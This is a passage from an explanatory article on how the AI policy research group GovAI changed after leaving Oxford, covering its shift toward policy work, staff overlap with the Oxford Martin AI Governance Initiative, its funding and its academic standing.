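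Eight of the 24 items on the 2021 list were in political science or history. In one, Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. They found that such radical plans can win broad support when people face an existential danger, but that the support may be weak or cynical. In another, Jeffrey Ding asked how the spread of widely useful technologies helps one great power overtake another.

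Dafoe or Ding wrote or co-wrote each of the eight. Dafoe went to DeepMind, and Ding became a professor at George Washington University, so GovAI lost its two main authors in these fields. GovAI still listed Zaidi, a historian at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, as an affiliate in August 2025, but not on its 2026 staff list.

GovAI still studies international politics, including competition between the United States and China and the effect of AI on military power. In 2021, Dafoe and Ding used the history of electricity to argue that technologies such as AI change military power broadly and after a delay. GovAI now approaches the subject more as a government would, asking how quickly AI will change military power, what prevents armed forces from adopting it, and what risks they run if they do.

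### How much of the change came from leaving

GovAI began to shift towards policy while it was still at Oxford. In a 2021 comment on *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Markus Anderljung dated the shift to the previous one or two years and gave three reasons for it, none of which depended on leaving the university: the field was maturing, policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and some people at GovAI were interested in policy work.

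Policymakers' demand for research grew much faster from 2023. A government drafting rules for AI companies may need an answer within weeks, while a journal can take a year or more to publish a paper. GovAI's researchers could release a preprint at once and submit it to a journal later, but they had less reason to spend time on the submission when policymakers were already reading the preprint.

Leaving probably strengthened this tendency by removing some of the pressure to publish in academic journals. The Faculty of Philosophy had valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, which academics usually need for promotion. GovAI can promote someone for a useful report or a memo to a minister.

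GovAI was also free to recruit people for their government experience. Three of its nine Research Scholars in May 2024 had such experience. Oliver Ritchie had advised ministers at the British Treasury, Claire Dennis had been an American diplomat, and Leonie Koessler had worked for the German government. A university could also have hired them, but a philosophy faculty would have had less reason to value that experience.

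The work of Oxford's newer group suggests that demand would have changed GovAI's topics even if it had stayed. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative helps decision-makers develop regulation and international standards for advanced AI, and prepares graduates for careers in government, industry and civil society. These aims closely resemble GovAI's, but the two organizations share a senior researcher, so the comparison is not independent evidence.

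### The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

Robert Trager leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative with Michael Osborne, a specialist in machine learning. Before moving to Oxford, Trager was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. He joined GovAI as a visiting senior researcher in 2020 and is still its international governance lead. He has published in the *American Political Science Review* and *International Organization*, according to the Initiative's profile, *Robert Trager*.

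Besides Garfinkel, five people on GovAI's 2026 list of staff and affiliates also appear on the Initiative's staff page. Dafoe and Joslyn Barnhart are visiting fellows there. Elias Groll, GovAI's senior research editor, and Andrew Sutton, a GovAI affiliate who studies AI and the financial system, are research affiliates. Toby Ord, formerly on GovAI's board, is a senior researcher.

The two organizations also list some of the same research. At least six of the papers on Trager's page also appear in GovAI's annual reports for 2023 and 2025, including work on computing power, international institutions and the safety limits that AI companies should set. Anyone comparing their output would have to avoid counting these papers twice. GovAI also listed a 2025 paper that Ord wrote alone, although he worked at Oxford. It examined how AI governance changes when companies improve their systems by using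 more computing power to answer each question.

The Initiative can offer doctoral training, which GovAI cannot. In April 2026 it listed 14 affiliates studying for a DPhil, Oxford's name for a doctorate. It also has studentships for people who want to combine technical work on AI with governance. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025) records that Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder, recommended about $5.4 million over four years for this technical programme. The money supports postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics.

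Open Philanthropy therefore pays for similar work at both GovAI and Oxford. It can support fellowships, policy advice and quick research at GovAI, and degrees and academic posts at Oxford. This division makes GovAI's loss of doctoral supervision less serious for the field, but GovAI depends on another organization for academic training that it might once have provided with FHI.

### Whether GovAI lost standing

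The publication count is good evidence that GovAI became less academic. Its 2020 list included papers in *International Organization*, the *Journal of Politics*, the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* and *Security Studies*. None of the eight academic papers in its 2023 report appeared in those journals. Political scientists deciding whom to hire or cite would have less reason to follow GovAI than in 2020.

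Its network is also less academic than a university centre's would normally be. GovAI lists 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows in 2026, and describes only Zhang and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, as professors at an ordinary university. Lennart Heim is a professor at a graduate school run by RAND. The board is more academic, because Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh work at universities.

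But readers may judge a paper more by its authors and where it appeared than by the legal status of the group behind it. Korinek's article reached economists because the *Journal of Economic Literature* published it, and he would have been a professor at Virginia whether or not GovAI belonged to Oxford. GovAI says its researchers have also published in *Science* and at NeurIPS, but its contribution to such papers varies. One paper in *Science*, from December 2021, had 12 authors, and only Anderljung was on GovAI's core team.

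Experts outside GovAI have continued to trust its staff with scientific work, despite its departure from Oxford and its lower share of academic papers. Garfinkel and Manning helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which Bengio led. Stephen Clare, a former GovAI research manager, is the lead writer of the next edition.

Even at Oxford, some of GovAI's most influential research was not in a journal. Dafoe and his co-authors released *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* as a preprint in 2020. GovAI says the paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation for research on the subject.

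GovAI has more responsibility to check its own work when it publishes without a journal. In a 2025 report on bioterrorism, for example, Luca Righetti modelled how much the risk would rise if AI added 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates able to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. In this scenario, the annual chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1%, equivalent to 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

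Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) reviewed the report. Their median estimates were similar to Righetti's, though all of them were very uncertain. That is more scrutiny than many think-tank reports receive and more reviewers than most journals use. But reviewers chosen for an in-house report can usually only advise, and GovAI itself makes the final decision on publication, whereas a journal editor can reject a paper.

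Junior researchers probably lose the most from GovAI not being part of a university. GovAI can give them contacts, supervision and experience of policy work, but a fellowship does not replace a doctorate, and a set of reports may count for little in an academic job application. From its first group of Research Scholars, GovAI highlighted people who went on to the think tanks Demos and RAND and one who founded an organization for dialogue between American and Chinese researchers, but it did not mention anyone in a university post.

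Some people move from GovAI to universities. GovAI says former participants have held roles at Yale, Harvard, Stanford and Oxford, but not how many people or which roles. Ben Bucknall was both a GovAI Research Scholar and an affiliate of the Oxford group, according to the Oxford Martin School's page *Ben Bucknall*. He then began a doctorate in engineering science at Oxford, where he still studies how outside researchers can get enough access to AI systems to test them.
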